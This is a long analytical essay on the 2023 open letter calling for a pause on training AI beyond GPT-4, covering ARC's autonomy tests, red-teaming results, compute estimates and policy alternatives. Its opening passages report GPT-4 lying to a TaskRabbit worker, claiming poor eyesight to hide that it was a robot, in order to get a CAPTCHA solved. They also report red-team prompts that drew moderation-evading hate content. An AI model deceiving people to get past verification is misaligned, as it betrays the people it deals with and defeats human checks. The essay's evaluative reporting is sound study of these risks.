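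GPT-4 handled the hiring competently. It wrote the advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker from the list and passed on the details, and the worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. Its next step was to delegate the puzzle to a copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the puzzle either. A researcher replaced that step with a sentence saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle, but the site showed a second one.

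The worker asked only then, jokingly, whether "Mary" was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then sent the reply about its eyesight. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA too. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip, then went back to the login page. The puzzle had expired, perhaps because the human doing the browsing was slow. The researcher ended the run because they did not want to trouble the worker again.

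The model came up with the lie itself. Nobody had told it to deceive the worker or written that step for it, so the episode is real evidence about its honesty. But the researchers had already given the model a false human name to use, and they had chosen the website and the kind of help to buy. Without the researcher's hint, the model might never have gone back to the worker. ARC allowed such help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach.

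The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave two accounts of the TaskRabbit episode, and both differ from the log. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking a TaskRabbit worker to complete Captcha verification". People prompted the hiring, but the model came up with the trick, and the model never got through the verification. FLI's April policy brief describes GPT-4 "explicitly deceiving a human into bypassing" a CAPTCHA. The worker had opened the account and solved one puzzle before the model lied, and the log doesn't show whether an honest answer would have put the worker off. Vice correctly reported that GPT-4 had hired an unwitting worker, but the model was following an instruction and spending ARC's money.

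FLI is not solely to blame, because it was working from OpenAI's excerpt. The excerpt ends with the worker providing the results and omits the hint and the expired puzzle.

### Weapons and hacking

Bengio and Russell worried more about people misusing GPT-4 than about GPT-4 acting alone, and OpenAI had tested more widely for misuse. It engaged more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm so that the developer can fix the faults first. The experts, from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and disinformation, tested early versions and later ones that had some of the safety training. OpenAI cautioned that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

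In the tests on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, the experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but obscure information and explain it to non-experts, and thought people without scientific training would benefit most.

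The experts also found that many answers were too vague to use, and that some contained mistakes that could ruin or delay an attempt. Long answers and multi-step instructions were the least reliable, although they often sounded persuasive. The experts could not get the model to design new harmful biochemical substances. Building a weapon also takes materials and equipment that are hard to get, so OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough.

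One expert connected GPT-4 to software for searching the chemical literature and planning how to make compounds. With these tools, GPT-4 found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The test was harmless, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous chemicals. Like OpenAI's plugins, the tools made GPT-4 more useful for a risky purpose without another training run.

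The hacking results were milder. GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in a program if the code was short enough, but it did poorly at writing code to exploit them. It wrote realistic phishing emails when an expert gave it background on the target, but struggled to find that background itself. OpenAI judged its cybersecurity skills "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models. The disinformation experts were more worried, and thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. Their findings support Russell's fear of cheap, personalised persuasion more strongly than the weapons tests support a fear of new plagues.

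Many of the worst examples in the system card come from the early version, which had minimal safety training. The released model refused most of the same requests, but not all. It still wrote an antisemitic message when asked for one that would get past Twitter's moderation, and a program that scored people's attractiveness by race and gender. OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and in some cases "brittle". Refusing a request doesn't remove the knowledge from the model, so anyone who got around the refusals would have had roughly what the experts had.

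### How both sides used the results

Nothing in these tests suggested that GPT-4 could escape human control. ARC had looked for that ability and given the model a good deal of help, but it still failed on steps that a competent office worker could do. The tests are much weaker evidence about how far away the danger was, because a model that fails a task with one set of tools and prompts may succeed with better ones. Testing can therefore establish a minimum for a model's ability but not a maximum. The released GPT-4's three extra successes are a small example of how that minimum can rise.

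Kinniment and colleagues did not think their results gave good assurance about a next generation of models with, for example, 100 times the effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in method. They wanted tests partway through the training run to provide that assurance. They knew of no evidence that scores on tasks like theirs improve smoothly with scale, so they had no trend from which to predict the scores of larger models. Research on emergent abilities had already raised this problem, which here applied to the ability that FLI feared.

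This supports FLI up to a point. The people who knew most about GPT-4's ability to act alone could not vouch for its successor, and FLI wanted developers to be confident before they built anything stronger. But a hundredfold increase is enormous, and FLI's pause would have stopped much smaller ones. FLI's own "larger than GPT-4" wording would have covered a model with 10% more compute. Given how badly GPT-4 did, such a model very probably could not have survived on its own.

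Barnes, who had tested GPT-4, drew a line close to FLI's, but she proposed testing models beyond it rather than halting their training. In June 2023 she said that ARC did not consider models smaller than GPT-4 a concern, and that evaluators should check closely any model "significantly more capable than GPT-4". She wanted labs to scale up such models only if evaluators had found that the models could not plausibly replicate on their own, or if the lab could disclose some other argument that the result would be safe. Even then, she thought labs should probably scale up in reasonably small increments, with a check at each one.

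Barnes agreed with FLI that checks at the point of sale come too late. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, the same month that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, so if the model had been dangerous, ARC would have found out only after it existed. Barnes thought that using a model inside a lab could be almost as risky as releasing it to the public, and she wanted labs to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger one.

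OpenAI used the tests to help justify releasing GPT-4. It had looked for dangers and reduced some of them, and it described the release as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from use. FLI's policy brief cited the same system card to argue for compulsory outside audits, including for possible weaponisation. Neither misused the results. OpenAI relied on what GPT-4 had failed to do, while FLI relied on the few alarming things it had done and on how little anyone knew about the next model.

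Marcus suggested in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp to AGI", which gives little support to the view that its successor might take over. But he thought its effects on society were unpredictable because OpenAI had disclosed so little about how it worked. A reader could accept every unimpressive result in ARC's trial and still support a pause for that reason.

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up the race between labs and weaken safety standards, so it asked forecasters with strong track records how different launch plans might affect this. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months, or launching more quietly, would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental. FLI later asked for a delay of the same length, but in training new models rather than releasing a finished one.

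## How GPT-4's compute was estimated, and which systems the line would have covered

OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data, so a lab that wanted to follow the pause had no official figure to compare its next training run with.

OpenAI wrote that it planned to share more of these details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. An inspector checking a pause would have needed similar access, but only to one number, the training compute. The lack of detail has continued since GPT-4. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper, while its newer models come with a patchwork of system cards, launch posts and product pages.

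The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had suggested in its FAQ that the pause could apply above "some threshold" of training compute, but gave no number. In its April policy brief, FLI added that compute "largely correlates" with a general-purpose system's abilities and the size of its risks, and that governments could monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms because it is fairly easy to measure. The brief includes a chart with an estimate of GPT-4's compute by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to build AI systems. FLI could therefore have set a numerical threshold by mid-April, but it did not.

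### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, and many of their developers never disclosed the training compute. *Estimation* explains how Epoch AI estimates the missing figures.

If the hardware is known, the calculation is:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so large runs typically reach 30–50%. Epoch uses the example of ImageGPT, which OpenAI reported took the equivalent of about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations per second, so at 30% utilisation, 2,500 days comes to about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

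A second route ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × number of passes over the data

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Epoch prefers this method when it has the figures, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. The formula should count only the parameters that are active for a given token, which matters a lot for GPT-4. In a design called mixture of experts, the developer divides part of the model into sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them.

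When neither a model's hardware nor its size is known, researchers can estimate its compute from its test scores. They plot scores against compute for models whose compute they know, fit a curve, and read off the compute that matches the scores of the model in question. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute and found it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

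Estimating compute from test scores would be a poor way to enforce the GPT-4 line, because the reasoning is circular. FLI proposed compute as a stand-in for a system's power, and these estimates use the system's power to infer its compute. They would be too high for a lab with unusually good methods. Epoch advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores.

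### Estimates of GPT-4

In March 2023, a careful outsider relying on the published evidence could get GPT-4's compute badly wrong. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) took OpenAI's published graph of prediction error, assumed that GPT-4 followed the scaling laws of 2020, and inferred a model of around 17 trillion parameters trained on about 28 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the formula above gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, well over a hundred times the figure that Epoch uses now. One likely cause is that OpenAI's graph showed only error on code, which the paper assumed was comparable to error on ordinary language.

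Cottier's estimate was available within weeks. According to the caption in FLI's brief, GPT-4 took approximately 700% more compute than the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and 7,000% more than GPT-3, or about 8 times and 71 times as much, respectively.

The base figures can be checked against Wei and colleagues' 2022 table of emergent abilities, which lists GPT-3 at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying that by 71 gives 2.1 × 10^25. Minerva isn't in the table, but it was a version of PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text, so it should have used slightly more than PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24. Eight times PaLM's figure is 2.0 × 10^25. Both percentages therefore give a little over 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This confirms the brief's arithmetic but doesn't test Cottier's estimate, since both percentages came from it.

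Better evidence arrived in June, when George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving company, said that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports that other AI specialists thought he was probably right and that OpenAI made no statement.

Patel and Wong (2023) gave a fuller account on 10 July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for subscribers to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Its details soon leaked onto Twitter. The article described GPT-4 as having 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two active at a time. It put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens and the training cost at around $63 million.

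KDnuggets (2023), summarising the leak, adds that about 55 billion parameters handle attention (the part of the model that relates words to one another) and that about 280 billion are active for each token. These numbers are consistent. Two experts plus the attention parameters make 277 billion, and all 16 experts plus attention make 1.83 trillion, close to the reported total of 1.8 trillion. This makes a careless fabrication unlikely, though not a careful one. Six times 280 billion times 13 trillion is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly what Cottier had estimated three months earlier.

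That calculation would give 1.4 × 10^26 if GPT-4 used all its 1.8 trillion parameters for every token. KDnuggets also mentions two passes over at least some of the data, and if the 13 trillion tokens didn't already include the repeats, the compute total could be perhaps twice as high.

SemiAnalysis later also gave a hardware figure of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, on roughly 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. At its peak speed of 6.28 × 10^18 operations per second, that cluster could have done about 5 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the estimate implies 40–44% utilisation, well within the usual range. The same run would have used about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 2.6 × 10^25 at 50%.

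| Estimate | Inputs | GPT-4's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from scaling laws, March 2023 | 17 trillion parameters, 28 trillion tokens | about 3 × 10^27 |
| Cottier, April 2023 | 8 times Minerva, 71 times GPT-3 | about 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Leak, July 2023 | 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | about 2.2 × 10^25 |
| SemiAnalysis, later | 20,000 chips for 90–100 days | 2.15 × 10^25 |
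| Epoch AI, current | Reported hardware and training time | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last four rows agree to within about 5%, but GPT-4's compute is less certain than that suggests. The leak and the hardware figure come from the same newsletter, and Epoch's current number rests on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. The best support for the leaked figure is that Cottier's estimate, made before the leak, matched it.

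One outside check comes from the start-up Inflection, which reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Inflection had disclosed that its previous model, Inflection-2, used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much, as Epoch assumes, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 20% above Epoch's figure, and it depends on Inflection having had good information about a competitor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, may have had better information than most, since Nvidia made the chips. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes him as saying that a model with trillions of parameters needs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, though he didn't name GPT-4 there.

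Epoch calls its figure "low-precision" in its list of the largest models, and its notes on method give GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. That range would run from about 7 × 10^23, roughly a quarter of PaLM's compute, to 6.5 × 10^26, more than Epoch's estimate for any model on its list. Both ends seem very unlikely given what else is known. An error of a factor of two either way seems quite possible, and a factor of three would not be astonishing.

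### Where an error of that size matters

Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute matters most to a pause when a run is close to the line. In the year or so after the letter, developers trained several models with about as much compute as GPT-4. The table shows whether a ban on using more compute than GPT-4 would have covered each one, treating Epoch's estimate for that model as exact. It uses three possible values for GPT-4's true compute: Epoch's figure, a third of that, and three times as much.

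| Model | Compute (FLOP) | If GPT-4 took 7 × 10^24 | If 2.1 × 10^25 | If 6.3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 1.6 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Each of the three models would be covered at some values in the range and not at others. Claude 3 Opus is the most sensitive to the estimate, because it would be over the line if GPT-4's true compute were just 25% lower than Epoch's figure. Gemini Ultra would still be covered if GPT-4's true compute were twice Epoch's figure, but not if it were three times as high. Coverage is even less certain because Epoch also inferred these two models' compute, using test scores for Claude 3 Opus and both test scores and hardware for Gemini Ultra.

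Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute doesn't affect whether much larger training runs are over the line. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. That gap is larger than any plausible error in the GPT-4 figure.

Some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while others count it as two, so two labs doing identical work could report totals that differ by a factor of two. Epoch counts the pair as two, to match how chipmakers describe their products. Epoch also ignores differences in numerical precision, although a 32-bit operation takes more hardware resources than a 16-bit one.

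A compute threshold also requires a decision about which operations count toward a model. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. In its analysis of why GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, it notes that GPT-5 probably used more once the experiments leading up to each model are included. A lab could therefore shift much of its work from the counted run into experiments. FLI would have had to settle these questions before anyone could use "some threshold", and that tedious work might have taken up half of the six-month pause.

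### Compute, parameters or test scores

FLI used "larger" to mean more training compute, but most newspaper readers probably took it to mean more parameters.

A limit on parameters would have covered different systems from a limit on compute. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-4's leaked total, but Epoch estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice as much compute as GPT-4. A limit based on total parameters would have let Meta train it during the pause. Even a parameter limit would have been ambiguous, because GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion for every token, more than the 280 billion that GPT-4 reportedly uses.

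The cases that people argued about, or would have had to argue about, come out like this:

| Case | More compute than GPT-4? | More parameters? | Better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model trained on better data | No | No | Possibly |
| Further pre-training of GPT-4 itself | Yes, by whatever amount is added | No | Probably |
| PaLM-E, Google's robot-controlling model | No | Fewer in total, more active | Worse on exams, better with robots |
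| GPT-4 given tools | No | No | Often, on tasks that need them |

A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion carefully chosen tokens, would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly less than GPT-4. If the line is about size, a lab could start training it without consulting anybody, even though with good enough data the model might beat GPT-4.

Training data can also raise a model's test score without making it much more capable. OpenAI included part of the training problems for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the test, against 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI disclosed this, and the improvement is probably mostly real, but a rule based on test results would need a way to distinguish a stronger model from one trained for the test. A lab could also stay under such a line by leaving out useful training data until the pause ended.

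Whether further training of GPT-4 would have crossed the line depends on how compute is counted. Epoch counts a base model's compute towards any model built on it, so resuming GPT-4's pre-training for even one day would have put the result above GPT-4. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately, so a heavily fine-tuned GPT-4 would have stayed exactly on the line however much better it became. Fine-tuning was the more likely of the two in 2023.

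It isn't clear which version of GPT-4 the comparison would use. OpenAI reported separate exam results for the model with and without image input. On a graduate admission test in mathematics, it scored at around the 80th percentile with image input and around the 62nd without. On the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest, it scored 60 out of 150 with image input and 48 without, but on the easier AMC 10 it scored 30 with and 36 without. The version that first went on general sale handled only text, so a rival that beat the product wouldn't necessarily have beaten the model OpenAI had trained.

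PaLM-E, which researchers at Google presented in March 2023, joined the language model PaLM to image inputs and used it to plan a robot's movements. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, suggested that it might already be more powerful than GPT-4, depending on what "powerful" meant, because it could hold a conversation about an image and also move a robot. PaLM had used about an eighth of GPT-4's compute and did much worse on the tests in OpenAI's report, solving 26.2% of the HumanEval programming problems compared with GPT-4's 67.0%. Most people would say that GPT-4 was more powerful, but they would be assuming that exams and code matter more than robots.

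A system can count as more powerful than GPT-4 if the test is narrow enough. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 80.9, while an earlier system built for that kind of test scored 88.4. A rule based on test results therefore needs a list of tests, weights for them, and someone to choose both. FLI had proposed none of these.

Tools need no training run, so the pause would have left them alone on any of the three readings.

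Compute is the best of the three as a rule that a lab could apply in advance, though it could still have covered models very different from GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's video model, Sora Turbo, took between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP to train, so it could have fallen on either side of the line. Over six months, better training methods would probably have distorted the comparison by less than the uncertainty in the estimate of GPT-4's compute.

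### Who was near the line in 2023

OpenAI said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but it was working on other models. Victor and Holmes report in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that its engineers had begun one called Arrakis in late 2022, meant to run ChatGPT more cheaply than GPT-4 could. OpenAI had scrapped its launch by the middle of 2023. A model designed to be cheap to run would probably have been under the line, though training such a model can still take a lot of compute.

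GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is harder to classify. Epoch estimates that its training used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. If those estimates were exact and OpenAI trained it from scratch that summer, the pause should have stopped it. But the 5% difference is far smaller than the error in either estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 Turbo crossed the line.

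The next run that was clearly much larger was for GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it probably began in May 2024, eight months after a six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have expired, and ended that September. On 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", as Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) also reported that day.

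The pause may also have covered an earlier OpenAI run. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, relaying a December 2024 Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 for more than 18 months and had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months. That puts the start of the project around June 2023 at the latest, about two months after Altman's denial. TechSpot, covering the same story, adds that the first run went more slowly than expected. If that run began soon after the project did, it fell within the six months and is the most likely OpenAI run for the letter to have delayed. It may not have been larger than GPT-4, though, since a slow first run sounds at least partly like a trial.

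Google's Gemini fits the letter much better. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, and it announced the finished models that December. Epoch estimates that the largest, Gemini Ultra, took about 2.4 times as much compute to train as GPT-4. FLI wanted labs to pause immediately, so Google would have had to stop partway through the run or put off starting it. If Google had then started or resumed training at the end of September, Gemini would probably have arrived in the first half of 2024. The delay might have been shorter than six months, because Google could have spent the pause working on data and fixing problems.

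It is less clear whether the line would have covered Anthropic's planned model. In April 2023 the press reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic described a model ten times as capable as the strongest systems of the day, needing compute on the order of 10^25 FLOP. A model that capable would have been the kind of system FLI wanted to stop. But the compute figure, taken literally, is about half of GPT-4's, so a rule based on compute would have allowed the model. "On the order of" could also include GPT-4's figure, so nobody could have settled the question without seeing Anthropic's actual plans.

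Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and Epoch considers its compute similar to GPT-4's. Its training data ran to August 2023, so much of its training probably took place near the end of the six-month pause FLI proposed, or after it.

A pause that every lab obeyed would almost certainly have delayed Gemini and might have delayed an early run for OpenAI's next model. It would have had little direct effect on anything else that is publicly known. On Epoch's figures, Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and all smaller models were under the line.

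### Whether the line was aimed at OpenAI

When the letter came out, commenters on LessWrong argued that nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 worked, so nobody else could tell whether a given system would be more powerful. They thought the request made sense only if FLI was addressing OpenAI. Some also objected that OpenAI was the only lab that would have to stop work at its frontier. Everyone else could carry on up to GPT-4's level, and OpenAI would lose six months of its lead to companies that some commenters trusted less. The result might be several labs that were about equally advanced, which they thought more dangerous than one lab with time to spare.

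FLI said in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". It was roughly right about the timing, as Google announced Gemini Ultra about nine months after the letter and Claude 3 Opus came out after about a year. But the gap was closing quickly. In July 2023 Patel and Wong named eight companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic, Tencent and Baidu, that they expected to match GPT-4 in the near term. They thought OpenAI was keeping its design secret because others could copy it, not because it posed an existential risk.

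Google was the lab with a large training run in progress and would have lost more than OpenAI by obeying the letter, so the claim that FLI had in effect targeted OpenAI looks weak in hindsight. One commenter had suspected at the time that Google might have unannounced work underway, noting that Google and DeepMind had announced earlier models such as PaLM and Gopher only when the research papers were ready. The letter understandably looked like an attack on OpenAI, partly because no other company had shown the public a model at GPT-4's level.

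Only OpenAI could apply the test exactly, but an independent auditor could have partly solved this problem. OpenAI had already set GPT-4's compute at 1 in its scaling graphs. An auditor who knew OpenAI's figure and a rival's plans could have told the rival whether it was above or below 1 without revealing either company's number to the other. OpenAI had said it was committed to independent auditing, but this arrangement needed its cooperation, and it would have had a strong reason to refuse if it expected the pause to hurt it.

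Some of the letter's defenders on the forum gave the better reply, that a rough line is enough when very few organisations can get near it. GPT-4 reportedly needed some 20,000 of the best chips for three months. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips and staff the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4. A government could have telephoned every company able to pay for such a run, asked what it was planning, and argued with each about the doubtful cases.

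A rough estimate of GPT-4's compute is enough to judge big jumps. OpenAI used about 71 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and according to Patel and Wong it had wanted to scale up 100-fold. If labs had planned another step of even ten times, anyone could have seen that they were over the line without knowing GPT-4's exact figure. A rough estimate is less useful for a run like Gemini, at two or three times GPT-4, and even less so if companies respond by planning runs just below the line. One commenter declined to sign partly because he expected a limit on scale to push researchers into getting more out of the same compute, which he considered the more dangerous kind of progress.

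The defence also held only for a short time, and a commenter who thought a pause was enforceable in early 2023 wasn't sure it would still be a year later. Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, had reached 33 by around the middle of 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by that December the largest data centre could do the equivalent of more than 20 GPT-4 training runs a month, and expects one Microsoft site to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Phone calls and case-by-case argument might have been enough for the six months FLI asked for, and perhaps for a year, but the much longer pause that the letter's safety standard seemed to require would have needed a written numerical threshold.

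## Other places to draw the line

A limit set in FLOP would have been easier to enforce but would still have left unexplained why labs should stop there. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the signatories for that explanation in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a blog post from the week the letter came out. He was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, but spoke only for himself.

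Aaronson asked whether the signatories would also have paused the printing press, why they chose six months, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He also asked how people who had ridiculed GPT as unimpressive could now call it dangerous. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he argued, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and labs should build it quickly. If GPT-4 was too smart, he wanted the critics to say so.

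A successor to GPT-4 that made half as many mistakes could still do more harm, because people give more important work to a model that seems more able. But that is mainly a reason to control how people use models, and it doesn't justify stopping training at GPT-4.

A friend who had signed the letter gave Aaronson a more modest reason. Academics had written papers about ChatGPT's safety, GPT-4 had made them obsolete within months, and the academics did not want GPT-5 to do the same. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. The friend's reason is still a coherent one for stopping at the newest model, and it fits a six-month pause better than the fear of extinction does.

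Aaronson thought one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. He couldn't yet fill in the missing steps between a GPT-5 training run and everyone dying.

### A lower ceiling with no end date

Aaronson disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky but thought his conclusions followed from his premises. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the danger lay in smarter-than-human AI, and that building it under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He also thought a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing. Someone who believes both can't draw a line just short of the danger, because nobody knows where the danger begins.

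Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to stop all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, including those run by governments and militaries. He estimated that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. Under his plan, governments would cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods improved. They would also track every AI chip sold and, as a last resort, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He later added that he had not proposed nuclear strikes and did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

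Yudkowsky gave one reason to worry about the next model in particular. He thought GPT-4 was probably only imitating talk of self-awareness, although nobody understood it well enough to be sure. If GPT-5 was as big a step as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he wrote, people could no longer say it was "probably not self-aware", and anyone that unsure of what they were building should stop. Few other arguments from 2023 apply specifically to the step after GPT-4, and this one depends on a guess about how big that step would be.

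The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later drafted an example treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and to allow for better algorithms.

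MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25, but it is closer to the letter's line after adjusting for better algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a cap meant to hold models at GPT-4's level would have to halve every nine months. If it started at GPT-4's compute in March 2023, it would reach 10^24 in the middle of 2026. MIRI's cap is therefore roughly the GPT-4 line in 2026 terms, though the nine-month figure is an average and could be well off.

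A lower compute threshold would cover many more people. With the kind of chips OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, and the same efficiency, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 1,000 chips for three months, and one of 10^22 takes roughly ten. Governments would be monitoring universities and small companies as well as the leading labs.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could reply that its own request could be carried out quickly because it covered only "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts". Its FAQ cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, banned some experiments and set rules for the rest. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause by a few cooperative people, but it offers little guidance for a ban that might last 30 years and that some countries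 would try to evade.

### Stopping when a model fails a test

A lab can also agree in advance to stop if its model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. The evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had tested whether GPT-4 could survive on its own, developed this idea into "responsible scaling policies" and published it in September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer states which abilities would be too dangerous to handle with its current safeguards, tests for them as it scales up, and pauses if it finds them before better safeguards are ready. Anthropic adopted a policy the same month and committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run. OpenAI published a similar framework in December.

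GPT-4 has no special status under these policies. A lab could train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute if tests along the way found nothing alarming, but would have to stop much sooner if they found evidence of danger. The halt would end when the safeguards were ready, which answers Aaronson's question about when to resume.

The Frontier Model Forum is a body set up by the leading labs. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a specific ability that could make a model unacceptably risky without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold would instead limit the estimated chance or amount of harm. The Forum thinks risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions, but also thinks nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough.

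People who preferred the GPT-4 line had a strong reply in March 2023. The tests hardly existed, a model that failed one might still pass it with better tools, and the labs would write their own policies and judge their own results. FLI and ARC wanted rather similar things, since FLI wanted labs to spend the pause writing safety protocols that outsiders would audit. They disagreed about whether labs should wait while people worked out the tests.

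Six months after the letter, David Manheim proposed sorting future models by risk into those that governments ban, those that need approval and those that developers may freely release (*What's in a Pause?*, 2023). He wrote that he could not support any concrete proposal for a temporary pause, because nobody had clear criteria for one or a way to monitor it. He suspected that developers could use a voluntary pause as cover for continuing their work and delaying releases slightly. He preferred an international body that could change its rules, because a fixed rule would soon be out of date.

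Manheim still used GPT-4 as a marker. He asked every country to pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system "larger than GPT-4" that an international regulator had not reviewed. He also wanted governments to monitor systems larger than GPT-3, with developers registering their training data and stating in advance what they expected a model to be able to do. His proposal required a review for models above the GPT-4 line, whereas FLI's would have stopped them. But if countries had passed the law without creating the regulator, the law would have become an indefinite ban.

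Manheim's example of a present danger was software that could design chemical weapons. One reader objected that this was a special-purpose model, which a pause on leading language models would not affect. Manheim answered that governments needed to track compute for both kinds of model. That answer addresses monitoring but not the objection to FLI's line.

### Products already in use

Another group of critics thought the letter was wrong to focus on training instead of deployment. The first footnote in the Future of Life Institute's letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Two days after the letter became public, all four rejected it. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they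 wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

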